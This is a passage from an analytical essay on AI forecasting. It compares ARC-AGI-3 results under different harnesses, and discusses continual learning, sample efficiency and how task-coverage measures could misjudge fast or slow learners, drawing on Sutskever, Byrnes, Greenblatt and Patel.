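| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More reasoning helps a lot under the standard harness but makes almost no difference with the adapter. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra scored 96.7 percent with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none. This is slightly puzzling if the adapter improves the score by preserving reasoning, because a model that does little reasoning has little to preserve. How the adapter handles the game's history may matter more.

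ARC Prize argues for a standard harness because the test should measure the model, not the ingenuity of the people who build software around it. A harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0 with or without the harness. The builders had seen only a few public games, and their harness helped on some of the others but not the rest. When OpenAI published its own results in July, ARC Prize replied that official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

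OpenAI responds that the standard harness tests its models in conditions nobody uses them in. It trains the models to retain their reasoning, and they retain it in both ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. When OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction, its term for condensing long conversations, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

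The Duke results are a good reason to exclude harnesses with strategies for particular games. They are a much weaker reason to exclude general memory settings, which contain no information about how to play. ARC Prize expected the most general ideas from harness research to end up inside the providers' systems. The adapter score seems more useful for estimating time to competence, because an employer would run the model with its memory on. The standard score measures the narrower ability to perform using only the notes the model decides to write.

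Either score is useful only in comparison with others from the same harness. Constantin notes that many reports, including The Next Web's own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although only Astra had the adapter. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also puts the two figures side by side, with a footnote about the harness. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent, compared with Sol's 7.8 percent. Opus 5's official score of 30.16 percent may also understate what it could do with better memory. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a run in which Opus 5 finished every level using the company's general-purpose harness. But outside developers normally have only the public games, so this result is probably not comparable with the official score.

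### Equal skill, unequal learning

If learning ability and skill always rose together, a forecaster could use either to estimate the other. Astra and Sol are a good test of whether they do, because the two scored almost equally on an index from the company Artificial Analysis that combines many benchmarks. The table uses the scores in OpenAI's launch announcement, except for Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score, which comes from ARC Prize's standard harness. OpenAI lists AutomationBench under professional work and Terminal-Bench Science under science.

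| Model | Artificial Analysis index | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | AutomationBench | Terminal-Bench Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.2 | 62.7% | 41.4% | 64.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1 | 30.2% | 26.9% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.9 | 7.8% | 18.1% | 22.4% |

On the index, the three models are within about two points of each other, with Opus 5 in front. On the games, Astra scores eight times as high as Sol and twice as high as Opus 5. The squared formula exaggerates these ratios. If each system had finished every level at a constant rate, Astra's 62.7 percent would mean it took about 1.3 times as many actions as the baseline, and Sol's 7.8 percent would mean about 3.6 times as many. But Sol also left many levels unfinished, so speed explains only part of the gap.

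Poor memory doesn't explain all of it, either. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol scored 38.3 percent on the public games, while Astra scored over 98 percent with similar settings on private games that ARC Prize designed to be harder. By then Sol had solved an open problem in mathematics, the cycle double cover conjecture, yet even with these memory settings it scored below the average human tester on games that most people can learn in a few minutes.

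The near tie between Astra and Sol in broad skill is less certain. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that Epoch AI's index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks, put Astra first with 169 points, ahead of 267 other models. Astra also beats Sol on every benchmark for which OpenAI reports both scores. On Artificial Analysis's tests, Astra gave far fewer false answers than Sol but did worse on professional work, banking support and reasoning over long documents. These gains and losses roughly cancelled out, and a different selection of tests would have given a different result.

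Gains in learning ability and in skill therefore differ in size. The model that improved most at learning unfamiliar games also improved at many other things, but an index of broad skill could miss almost all of the change. Similarly, in ARC Prize's own results, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small score nearly the same on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 (83.9 and 81.7 percent), but they score 72.44 and 2.55 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Differences in harness might explain some of this gap, but developers can also train for grid puzzles in the way the foundation describes, in which case a high score may reflect practice more than an ability to learn.

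All of these models have many skills, so they show that learning can lag behind skill, but not that a system with few skills can learn almost anything. The closest example of such a system is StochasticGoose, a small network that won a preview competition in 2025. It had no knowledge of the world beyond the games and scored 12.58 percent, far above the leading language models' scores at launch, though on different games. It predicted which actions would change the picture and tried as many of those as possible. This informed search could succeed by luck, and it would not help a system learn bookkeeping.

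The gap has also closed quickly among the best models. By November 2026, ARC Prize's list showed 100 percent for GPT-6.2, 99.09 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The list does not separate scores by harness, but its 99.95 percent for GPT-6 must come from the adapter, and the later scores may too. Many smaller or cheaper models still score below 10 percent, so ARC-AGI-3 can still distinguish among them, but distinguishing among the leading models requires a harder test.

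### A separate score for memory

A model can learn a game quickly and keep nothing from it afterwards. In *A Definition of AGI*, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues measure quick learning and retention separately. They score models against a well-educated adult on ten abilities, each worth up to 10 percentage points: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing, and speed.

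On-the-spot reasoning includes planning and inferring an unstated rule from feedback, which is close to what ARC-AGI-3 requires. Long-term memory storage is the ability to take in new information and keep it. The tests include remembering a story after a delay, carrying out a procedure when someone names it, and applying a user's corrections later without a reminder. Retrieval has its own score because a system may recall what it learned in training well but be unable to store anything new.

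GPT-4 scored 27 percent overall and GPT-5 scored 57 percent. GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and 7 of the 10 points for on-the-spot reasoning. Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, so none of the 30-point overall gain came from that ability.

Because the overall score is an average, a system with full marks on the other nine abilities and zero for memory storage would still score 90 percent, even though those abilities may not make up for the missing memory at work. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that such a system would have a kind of "amnesia" that would severely limit what it could do. For example, it might understand a company's accounts on Monday as well as an experienced auditor, then have to start from the beginning on Tuesday.

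These scores are for models from 2023 and 2025, and developers have since improved the software around them. In Codex, Astra can keep notes when its context fills up and search its earlier work, including details it didn't write down. This probably helps with long projects, and the adapter results show how much memory can matter within a single game. But ARC-AGI-3 tests only whether a model can work out a new game, so it doesn't show whether external memory is enough for continual learning in a job.

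### Do the games predict learning a job?

In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize argues that real tasks make the same demands of AI agents as its games, which it calls the lowest common denominator of novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation. A new employee does have to explore an unfamiliar system, infer what other people want and revise mistaken assumptions.

The games leave out much of what makes a job slow to learn, though. Most people finish a game within minutes, nothing in it changes until the player acts, and completing a level gives unmistakable feedback. A trainee underwriter may wait years to find out whether a policy was a good risk, and must meanwhile learn specialised knowledge, the firm's informal rules and colleagues' habits. The games deliberately exclude specialised knowledge because it would give some players an advantage, which makes them a fairer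 test of general learning but less like a job.

There is some evidence that the ARC-AGI series has predictive value. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 improved little while developers were mainly making language models larger, then rose when models that reason before answering arrived in late 2024. The ARC Prize Foundation regards this rise as an early signal of the programming agents that followed. But it also observed that automation with such models works where the model already knows enough about a field and can get exact feedback on its answers. Success in those fields may be due as much to developers' investment in data and automatic checking as to any general ability to learn.

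In the last two columns of the table above, Astra, Opus 5 and Sol rank in the same order on AutomationBench and Terminal-Bench Science as on the games, although they are nearly tied on Artificial Analysis's index. Perhaps the ability to cope with unfamiliar games also helps with long practical tasks. Three models are far too few to establish this, and the order doesn't hold on every benchmark. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Sol scored 83.0 percent and Opus 5 scored 73.2 percent.

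A nearly perfect game score doesn't imply nearly perfect professional work. Astra scored 99.9 percent on the games with the adapter, but only 41.4 percent on AutomationBench. The two results are compatible, because AutomationBench measures what a system can do now, and Astra might improve quickly with practice. Until someone tests that by letting it practise, game scores are reasonable evidence of how a model begins to learn an unfamiliar task, but weak evidence of how long it needs to become good at a job.

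The foundation's own expectations show how uncertain such inferences are. In the spring of 2026 it wrote that machines were still far from the kind of highly efficient adaptation that leads to fundamental innovation. By September Astra had used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels, and Chollet had brought forward a forecast for AGI, according to Pixel Magazine. Models may have become much better at adapting, or game scores may be easier to raise than the foundation had thought, for instance by training on large numbers of similar games. The private games make such training less effective but can't rule it out.

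### Is the gap in sample efficiency real?

Sample efficiency is how much a learner learns from each example or attempt, and people seem to be far more sample-efficient than machines. A twelve-year-old has heard something like 100 million words, while developers train leading language models on tens of trillions of word fragments. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, but self-driving systems train for years on vast amounts of driving data. If this gap reflects a basic weakness in how machines learn, today's models may need a long time to learn any job their training didn't cover.

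Such comparisons ignore what people already know. Before the first driving lesson, a teenager has spent well over a decade learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. In 2018, Dubey and colleagues showed how much people rely on this kind of knowledge by disguising the objects in a simple platform game, so that players could no longer recognise things such as ladders and monsters. With the main visual cues hidden, people needed more than 20 minutes for a game that normally took under two, and their exploration became almost random. Hiding most of these cues made little difference to a learning program tested on a smaller, related game, because it had never used them.

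But prior knowledge doesn't explain everything. A fairer comparison would give a general learning program the equivalent of 18 years of videos, books and virtual worlds, followed by 30 hours at the wheel. No existing program could learn to drive that way. If one could, car companies would surely prefer it to their current methods. The quantity of a child's sensory experience can't be decisive either. Most of the data that reaches the brain is visual, yet people born blind become just as capable in anything that doesn't depend on sight.

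People may also get more from each experience by replaying it or imagining alternatives. Some game-playing programs similarly learn a model of the game and practise inside it, which greatly reduces the number of real games they need. The practice takes extra computation, but that would be well worth it for work where mistakes are expensive or feedback is rare.

The gap therefore looks real for building a capable system from nothing, but much smaller for a capable system that has to learn one more thing. ARC-AGI-3 measures the second kind of learning, and the best models now match people on it. That result warrants some caution because Chollet's 2019 rules exclude AI systems with more extensive priors than the core knowledge the test assumes, and a model trained on much of the internet has far more. The human testers presumably knew some video games too, but the score doesn't adjust for either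 side's prior knowledge.

A system may learn a job quickly because it learns efficiently or because it already knows something similar, and time to competence doesn't distinguish between the two. This is a serious flaw in a measure of intelligence, because the model may be drawing on knowledge it gained from enormous amounts of training data. The distinction also matters when the work is unlike anything in that data. Prior knowledge then helps less, and a model that had depended on it could take much longer to learn than its earlier performance would suggest.

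## Would a fast learner with few current skills be missed?

All the leading models on ARC-AGI-3 had many skills before they saw their first game. A narrow fast learner, by contrast, could do little at first but could quickly learn almost any human task. Nobody has built one, and the case for taking the idea seriously comes mainly from the researchers Ilya Sutskever and Steven Byrnes. Neither was writing about task coverage, but both expect the most powerful AI to depend more on its ability to learn than on the skills it starts with.

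### A superintelligent fifteen-year-old

In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Patel interviewed Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the research company Safe Superintelligence, in November 2025. Sutskever thinks two terms have distorted how people imagine advanced AI. "AGI" caught on as a reaction to narrow AI, such as chess programs that could beat Garry Kasparov but do nothing else. "Pre-training" then became the standard recipe, and more of it made a model better at almost everything at once. People came to picture a system that can already do everything when it leaves the laboratory.

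Sutskever says that human beings are not AGIs by that standard. A person has a foundation of skills but lacks a huge amount of knowledge, and makes up for it through continual learning. He imagines a superintelligence that resembles a brilliant, eager 15-year-old who doesn't know much yet. After its developer releases it, someone tells it to become a programmer or a doctor, and it learns the job by trial and error.

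Patel contrasted this with OpenAI's charter, which he remembered as requiring AI that can do every job. Sutskever agreed that he meant a mind that can learn every job. The charter requires only "most economically valuable work", but the contrast holds because the charter describes what a system can do and doesn't mention learning. Sutskever expected AI that learns as well as people do in 5 to 20 years, or between about 2030 and 2045.

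### Byrnes's three views

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) distinguishes three views of what has to happen before AI can work in a new field, such as industrial design. Economists, and others who see AI as a normal technology, expect people to do a lot of research and development first. Researchers who think language models will lead to AGI agree that this is true today, but expect other AI systems to take over that work. Byrnes thinks it will eventually be unnecessary, because copies of a single AI design could work out how to do the job themselves. The world's 8 billion people share more or less one brain design, and those who want to do industrial design can work out how.

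Byrnes makes the same point about robots. People become much better at operating an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within a few hours, and no engineer has to write a new algorithm for them. He expects a good enough learner to control robots in the same way, without any person or machine inventing the software beforehand.

Byrnes understands superintelligence as mainly the ability to figure out what one doesn't know. A million very fast AI systems, each more capable than the mathematician John von Neumann, might at first be unable to answer a question about cryptocurrency if their training happened to include nothing about it. After a day of reading and trying out the code, which at their speed would amount to months or years of study, they would understand the subject better than any human expert. In the notation introduced earlier, work on cryptocurrency is missing from C(0) but included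 in C(1 day).

Byrnes expects a superintelligence to know a lot about many subjects, so its current task coverage might well be high. Sutskever's 15-year-old is much closer to a fast learner with few current skills.

These ideas support an objection to task counts only if four premises hold. First, a system that can quickly learn almost any job is possible. Second, it could exist before anyone had trained it for most jobs. Third, a task count would then give it a low score. Fourth, its effects on the world would follow soon enough for that score to mislead people.

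### The evidence from people

Both researchers treat people as proof that a fast, general learner is possible. Byrnes regards the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as a more or less uniform learning algorithm made of about 100 million repeating units. In his view, it starts in a random state and has to learn what it knows. For readers who doubt this, the whole brain supports the same point. Its design has to fit into the rather small human genome, and that design changed little after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with this brain invented farming, science, computers and rockets. Evolution can't have prepared them for each of these, since none has any obvious connection to life on the African savannah.

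Sutskever's version allows more room for what people inherit. Our ancestors relied on seeing and moving for many millions of years, so evolution may have supplied much of what a child needs to do both. Sutskever remembers being keen on cars at five and thinks he could already recognise them well enough to drive. Mathematics and programming are far too recent for evolution to have helped in the same way, yet people learn them reliably too. He infers that people have a better way of learning. He told Patel that one possible obstacle to copying it is that human neurons may do more computation than researchers think.

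Some people doubt that brains contain a secret that AI researchers have missed. A commenter on Byrnes's post cited the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who thinks machine learning has already uncovered many of the cortex's secrets. The commenter also noted that several quite different network designs have matched the transformer, the design behind most language models, without clearly beating it. This suggests that most of the gains come from scale, although all these designs may simply share the same weakness.

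Byrnes argues that a much better learning algorithm could exist even if companies that spend billions of dollars on AI haven't found it, because simple ideas can go undiscovered for a long time. Suitcases could have had wheels many years before they did, and in 2025 the Riemann hypothesis, a famous math problem, was still open despite a million-dollar prize. He argues that a problem this hard can still have a simple answer, since mathematicians have often struggled for a long time to find proofs that look elegant afterwards. Language models may help with the search, but Byrnes expects them to be only ordinary research tools, much like search engines.

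Humans are better evidence that a learner can be general than that it can be fast. American doctors spend some two decades growing up and getting a general education, then four years in medical school and at least three more in hospital training. Patel guesses that new employees at Safe Superintelligence become net productive in about six months, but those employees are already trained researchers. Byrnes thinks that training a brain-like system from a random state to the level of an adult could take only a couple of weeks, because computers run faster than brains and can process many experiences in parallel. But this is a guess about an algorithm nobody has found, and faster computation helps less when feedback from the world is slow.

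A learner that needs weeks or months for each job is therefore possible in principle. A learner as good as a person is certainly possible, though it might need years for some jobs. Neither Byrnes nor Sutskever can say much about when anyone will build one. Byrnes estimates 5 to 25 years and doesn't rule out longer.

### Would it still be narrow when it arrived?

A fast learner might never be narrow, because its developers would have good reasons to train it broadly before release. They already have an enormous amount of text and know how to use it. Ryan Greenblatt, who introduced the term TED-AI, raised a form of this objection in a comment under Byrnes's post. He thinks practically any approach to AI can make some use of imitation, meaning training on what people have written and done. Early versions of a new approach would be weak, so developers would probably combine them with language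 models, and the combined system would start with a language model's breadth.

Byrnes doubts that imitation would help. A language model that often sees a phrase in a certain context will produce the phrase there itself. If Bob says something Alice doesn't understand, she asks him what he means. A module in her brain that made her repeat Bob's words would probably get in the way of her understanding them. Greenblatt answers that language models do more than repeat. For example, training on miscellaneous code makes them better at many other things. Developers only need to find some way to use human data, even if a brain-like algorithm can't use it directly.

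Greenblatt seems to be right about breadth. A system can learn from a text without imitating it, as people do with textbooks. A system that learns quickly should get more out of a library than today's models do, so a developer who withheld those texts would be giving up an easy improvement.

Learning ability may even result from broad training. Greenblatt described how this could happen in a 2026 interview with Patel, *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*. Developers would build a huge number of training environments in which a system has limited resources, can make serious mistakes, and has to work out its situation from feedback. After enough of these, it would be good at picking up new kinds of work. It could then join the chipmaker TSMC and become a good engineer there, even though its training had included nothing about TSMC. If fast learners develop this way,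 they will have many skills before they can learn quickly, so a fast learner with few skills won't occur.

Greenblatt points to how quickly models now learn unfamiliar software. He estimates that within an hour, a model such as Anthropic's Mythos 5 can understand a very large codebase about as well as a person could after a few weeks. Its understanding then levels off well below that of someone who has worked on the code for two years. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet may have matched only about a day of human study. So models have become faster learners as well as more skilled, at least in programming, where they get the most practice. The results of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on unfamiliar games suggest that learning speed and skill don't always improve together, but both models had broad skills.

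Patel is less sure that such learning will carry over to work that developers can't easily simulate, such as running a company. He thinks that even very bright people do badly outside the fields they know, such as a new graduate put in charge of negotiating with Iran. Greenblatt responds that the graduate would do pretty well with time to practise and talk to experts, since most fields are fairly shallow. The two may disagree less than they appear to, because Patel is describing what the graduate can do on the first day and Greenblatt is describing what they could do after time to prepare.

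A fast learner might still start with low task coverage, even if it has read widely, because reading about a job doesn't bring anyone up to professional standard. A good deal of what employees know is specific to their employer, and much of it has never been written down. Someone who has read every accounting textbook may still need months in an accounts department before their work no longer needs checking.

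The developer may also have no interest in selling the system's work. Safe Superintelligence had raised $3 billion by the time of the 2025 interview and had no product. Sutskever told Patel that companies with products have to devote computing power, staff and some of their research to customers' needs, while his could concentrate on research. Such a company might well have a strong learner before it had any reason to train it for a job such as accounting. Byrnes expects developers of the next kind of AI to release little or nothing before superintelligence. Their systems would need so little computing power that the developers would be in no hurry to earn money from them, and an engineer preparing one for customers could instead spend the time making it much better.

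A system from a large AI company would probably begin with everything the company's existing models can do, so a starting point of 5 percent seems unlikely. A large gap between what the system can do on its first day and a year later is much more plausible. Byrnes's scenario also falls outside Davidson's forecasts, though not necessarily outside the definition of AGI they use. In the version of the report published by Open Philanthropy, the framework assumes that developers will reach AGI by improving and scaling up current approaches, and it doesn't model the discovery of a new one.

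### What the count would show

The narrow fast learner in the earlier example could do 5 percent of tasks by value and needed three months to learn each of the others. A count of present skills includes only that 5 percent. Davidson's one-year window also includes the other tasks if learning them counts as part of the setup and pays for itself.

Both conditions seem reasonable for this system. Employers already accept months of low productivity from new recruits, and an AI system has to learn a job only once, since its developer can copy the result. Suppose training a system to do a hospital pharmacist's paperwork costs $3 million and saves each hospital that uses it $400,000 a year. One hospital alone would need more than seven years to recover the cost, but if 500 hospitals shared it, each would pay $6,000 and recover the money within a week. Davidson's wording doesn't specify whether to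 judge profit for one employer or for all of them together, and for a fast learner this could decide whether a task counts.

A learner that took 18 months per task instead of three would still be extraordinary. It could become a doctor in less than a quarter of the seven years that American doctors spend in medical school and hospital training, and could learn any other profession just as quickly. But its one-year score would be only 5 percent, the same as with the 13-month learning time considered earlier. That is too low even for 20%-AI, the marker for the start of takeoff.

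A more realistic learner would take longer to learn some tasks than others. It might be able to do 5 percent of tasks now and need two months to learn another 35 percent, eight months for 30 percent, 18 months for 20 percent, and four years for the last 10 percent.

| Adaptation window | Three months for every task | 18 months for every task | Mixed times |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% | 5% |
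| 3 months | 100% | 5% | 40% |
| 1 year | 100% | 5% | 70% |
| 18 months | 100% | 100% | 90% |

If the learner with mixed times took twice as long over everything, its one-year coverage would fall from 70 to 40 percent, which is a large drop but no longer a collapse. A one-year window would therefore seldom miss a fast learner altogether. More often, the learner would get a middling score, and an evaluator could easily mistake it for a system with the same score that was not going to improve.

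A low score can be correct. An AI system that needs 18 months to learn most jobs can't take over those jobs this year, so anyone asking what AI could readily do this year should count it as weak. But the score can mislead a forecaster who treats it as a measure of how far AI still has to go. Byrnes warns of a similar problem with safety tests. A system that keeps learning may fail to understand something during the test and figure it out later, so a correct result can soon become wrong.

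The score for the system Byrnes has in mind also depends on what counts as the system. Before training, a brain-like algorithm can do nothing, so C(0) is zero. If his guess of a couple of weeks is right, it would reach the level of a capable adult within a month and could start learning jobs from there. But Davidson's window presumably covers adapting an existing model, not training a new one from a random state, so none of this learning would count toward the untrained algorithm's score.

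### Does it matter who does the work?

A commenter on Byrnes's post saw no important difference between his second view, in which AI systems develop what a new field requires, and his third, in which they simply learn the work. Both produce a system that can do the job, and people also have to plan how to learn a skill or go to school for it. The commenter thought it makes little difference what the process consists of, as long as it is quick and cheap.

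Byrnes replied with the example of an AI system that has to run a restaurant. Researchers who expect progress to come from language models would probably train the model on emails and files collected from successful restaurant owners, or have it practise in a simulated restaurant. No human owner has ever learned the business that way. Collecting the data may be slow or expensive, and for some work it doesn't exist. But he agreed that the method would hardly matter for the speed of takeoff if it were always as quick, cheap and feasible as human learning.

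The reader accepted that the difference was real but expected it to have little effect on takeoff. Running a restaurant is easy enough that AGI could probably do it without special training data. For harder work, even an excellent learner would benefit from preparing such data, because many copies can use what one system learns.

Time to competence includes whatever help a system needs, regardless of its source, but the method of learning affects how long it takes. For bookkeeping, which has left behind millions of records, collecting data and learning on the job might take about equally long. A machine that went on sale last month has no such records, so a system that depends on prepared data has to wait until someone produces them, while a system that learns from experience can start practising. The choice of method therefore matters most for new work, and a count based on a fixed list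 of existing tasks includes very little of it.

### How long would the miss last?

A count of current skills will include a fast learner's new skills once it has learned them, so the error should last no longer than the learning. Suppose developers start training the 18-month learner for all its remaining tasks on the same day. Six months later, each task is only a year away, and C(1 year) jumps from 5 to 100 percent. Current coverage makes the same jump a year after that. The system would have been missed for six months using Davidson's window, and for 18 months using a count of current skills. Such delays look small compared with the decades that separate some forecasts.

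But the delay also includes any time before training begins. If a company first spends two years running experiments on a strong learner in its laboratory, the delay grows by two years. Training on some tasks may also have to wait for computing power or for people who can teach them. If developers could train the system on only half its remaining tasks at a time, it would need three years to learn them all.

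Sutskever told Patel that one company might use a great deal of computing power and experience to become superb at litigation, while others do the same in other fields, and that rivals wouldn't want to repeat all that learning. Patel objected that a company with a human-like learner could set one copy to learn each job in the economy. Both could be right if ordinary competence takes much less computing power and experience than excellence. Task coverage requires only professional-level performance, so in that case the number of tasks covered would rise quickly even while companies continued to specialise.

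AI could have large effects on the world before the count rises much. In the 2026 interview with Patel, Greenblatt argued that AI good enough at designing chips, robots and factories could transform the world through research and development alone, even if it remained poor at politics. If these kinds of research made up 3 percent of all tasks by value, a developer who trained the 18-month learner for them first would raise its current coverage only from 5 to 8 percent. The system might by then be doing the work with the largest consequences.

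Sutskever is more cautious about how quickly effects would follow. He expects strong economic pressure to use AI that can learn jobs quickly, and thinks its widespread use could bring very rapid growth for some time. But he told Patel that the world is very large, different parts of it move at different speeds, and regulation could hold the system back. On this view, employers would see the learner improve at real jobs for some time before it changed the economy, and a regularly updated count would show the improvement.

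Byrnes expects much less warning, because he thinks very little research or computing power separates the first impressive brain-like system from superintelligence. Greenblatt disagrees, and expects someone to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on cheap hardware. They would do this by using a less efficient version of the same approach on far more computing power. Another reader argued that natural selection proceeds by small steps, so the brain's algorithm probably consists of many improvements that were each useful when they appeared. Partial copies of it should therefore be useful too.

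A third reader answered that engineers don't have to add the parts in the order evolution did. The steam engine developed gradually from cruder machines, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may find that nothing works until the last piece is in place. If brain-like AI is like that, its task coverage will stay close to zero until shortly before it can learn almost anything. If Greenblatt is right, people will put partial versions to work, and task coverage will start to rise while the AI is still far from complete.

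## Would a broadly skilled system that learns poorly be counted too soon?

Something like the broad slow learner may already exist, whereas the narrow fast learner is hypothetical. Current language models can do parts of many jobs, but ordinary use doesn't change their weights. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Sutskever and Greenblatt, has made the best-known argument that this prevents them from replacing workers. If he is right, task coverage could approach 100 percent while employers still needed many of their staff.

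### Skills on the first day and after six months

By June 2025, Patel (2025) had spent over a hundred hours building small language-model tools for his podcast to make automatic transcripts readable, pick out clips worth posting and help draft essays. The models should have been very good at these tasks, which are short, self-contained and begin and end in text, but he rated their work five out of ten. The bigger problem was that their work didn't improve. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things about what he and the audience liked, and he had no way to give a model that sort of experience.

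The models did improve within a session. When Patel drafted an essay with one, its first few paragraphs were bad, but after he rewrote a paragraph and showed it the result, its suggestions for the next one became useful. It lost this improvement when the session ended.

A written summary can preserve some of what the model learned. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after the first mistake and handing the next pupil notes on what went wrong. No pupil would play Charlie Parker well on a first attempt, however good the notes became. The comparison favours his side, since playing an instrument is a physical skill and most office work is reading, writing and talking. He accepts that summaries work better for programming, which is mostly text. Even there, Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code often undid improvements it had worked out with him, because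 the summary had left out the reason for them.

Claude 4 Opus, a leading model at the time, could rewrite a transcript, yet Patel still paid a person to do it. A professional editor who has never heard the show might do no better than the model, but Patel's own editor would do much better after six months on the job. Whether transcript editing counts as a task the model can do therefore depends on which editor the evaluator compares it with, and definitions that require the level of a "human professional" don't specify this.

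Patel estimated that if AI progress stopped then, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had told him that even without further progress, companies could collect enough data on white-collar tasks to automate them within five years. Greenblatt agreed with Patel that mass automation would need further progress, but doubted that learning was usually the obstacle. In programming, the models of mid-2025 could not match people who had three hours for a task, mostly because the models got confused or were poor at acting on their own. Greenblatt also thought simple fine-tuning would probably fix Patel's podcast tools, but that nobody had yet turned it into an easy-to-use product.

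Rich Sutton, who helped pioneer reinforcement learning, has a more general reason to expect trouble. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says that the phrase "continual learning" would once have made no sense, because all learning was continual. Sutton and Javed, co-founders of Oak Lab, propose a "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's knowledge is always approximate and needs continual correction. A model with fixed weights would then fall behind even if it had been trained very well. Unlike Patel's problem, which arises on the day an employer starts using a model, this one gets worse the longer the model stays in use.

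Sutton also judges that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence, though nobody has a way to measure such a fraction.

### Adding skills one at a time

A developer who wants a model to do a new task can create a practice environment for it, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program with financial models to build and an automatic check on the results. If reinforcement learning in this environment works, the next release can do the task, and coverage rises by the task's share of economic value.

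Suppose a list has 1,000 tasks of equal value and a model can do 400 of them. Its developer needs nine months to add a task and has enough staff to finish 200 tasks a year. After three years, the model can do every task on the list, so C(0) has risen from 40 to 100 percent. But the model's time to competence on a task outside the list is still nine months.

AI companies were paying a supply chain of firms to build environments for skills such as navigating a web browser, and Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, took the scale of this work as evidence that models learn poorly. People don't rehearse every program they might use. Patel argued that if models would soon learn on the job, the preparation was pointless, and if they wouldn't, AGI was not close. Beren Millidge, now chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, drew a similar conclusion from the billions of dollars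 companies were spending on questions and worked answers from doctors and other experts. Millidge compared this to earlier expert systems, in which programmers wrote specialists' reasoning directly into software.

The spending doesn't prove quite that much, because even if a model could learn Excel in a week, it would be cheaper to teach it once and copy the result than to have every copy spend a week learning. Patel accepts this for common tools, but thinks people underrate how much of a job is specific to one workplace. He recalls a dinner where a biologist described checking slides to see whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or merely looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and training a model for it would be easy. But that training would suit the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and another laboratory would need its own. Training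 a model separately for every small part of every job would cost more than it saved.

Many such projects would fail the profit condition in Davidson's definition, so a strict reading would exclude these tasks. But a list with the single entry "classify cells in microscope images" might count the task as soon as a model could do it for one laboratory.

Training on enough tasks may also improve learning ability, as Greenblatt expects. Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, describes this as the developers' central bet. The rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores suggests that they are at least partly right. Task coverage can rise without learning ability improving, but the two may often rise together.

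Patel doubts that the bet will succeed everywhere, because some work is hard to practise. A thousand agents can attempt the same programming exercise, each with its own copy of the code. Amazon would detect and block them if they all tried the same purchase, though developers can build imitation websites. Nobody can build a copy of an election, a court case or a new business that is good enough to practise on thousands of times. The result may take years, and nobody can rerun events with one decision changed to see whether it mattered.

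An accurate task count would leave these tasks out, so they don't make a high score misleading. The score is misleading when it includes tasks that a model can practise in a general form but that differ between workplaces, as with the biologist's slides.

In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked why 2036 might still look fairly ordinary. Millidge described an outcome close to this, in which AI would be extremely good at anything people turned into a benchmark or a training environment, but a lasting gap between practice and reality would hold it back. He thought this unlikely, because reinforcement learning already produces some more general skills. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, described a repeating cycle in which a new model amazes people, they call it AGI, and after a month or so of use it begins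 to seem stupid.

### When the list goes out of date

Davidson's list of tasks is fixed in 2020, while work keeps changing. The computer scientist Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, expects the jobs of the future to be radically different from today's. *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, an essay from November 2025, argues that nearly every occupation changes continuously, and that when we credit a person with a skill, we normally assume they can keep up. It gives the example of AlphaStar, which could beat professional StarCraft II players in a short match. Its win rate levelled off, and some top players suspected this was because the top league was so small that they met it repeatedly and learned how to beat it, while the program learned nothing about them. This is only conjecture, but it illustrates how a fixed skill can lose value without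 getting any worse.

A simple calculation shows how much the lag matters. Suppose a system can do every task on a list. Each year, 5 percent of task value disappears and new tasks outside the system's skills take its place. Its developer starts adding each new task as soon as it appears and finishes L years later, so the system can do every task that is at least L years old. If old and new tasks are equally likely to disappear, coverage of current work settles at

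0.95ᴸ

This is about 86 percent with a lag of three years (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95) and about 99 percent with a lag of three months (the fourth root of 0.95).

| Years after the date of the list | Coverage of the original list | Coverage of current work, three-year lag | Coverage of current work, three-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 100% | 95% | 99% |
| 2 | 100% | 90% | 99% |
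| 3 | 100% | 86% | 99% |
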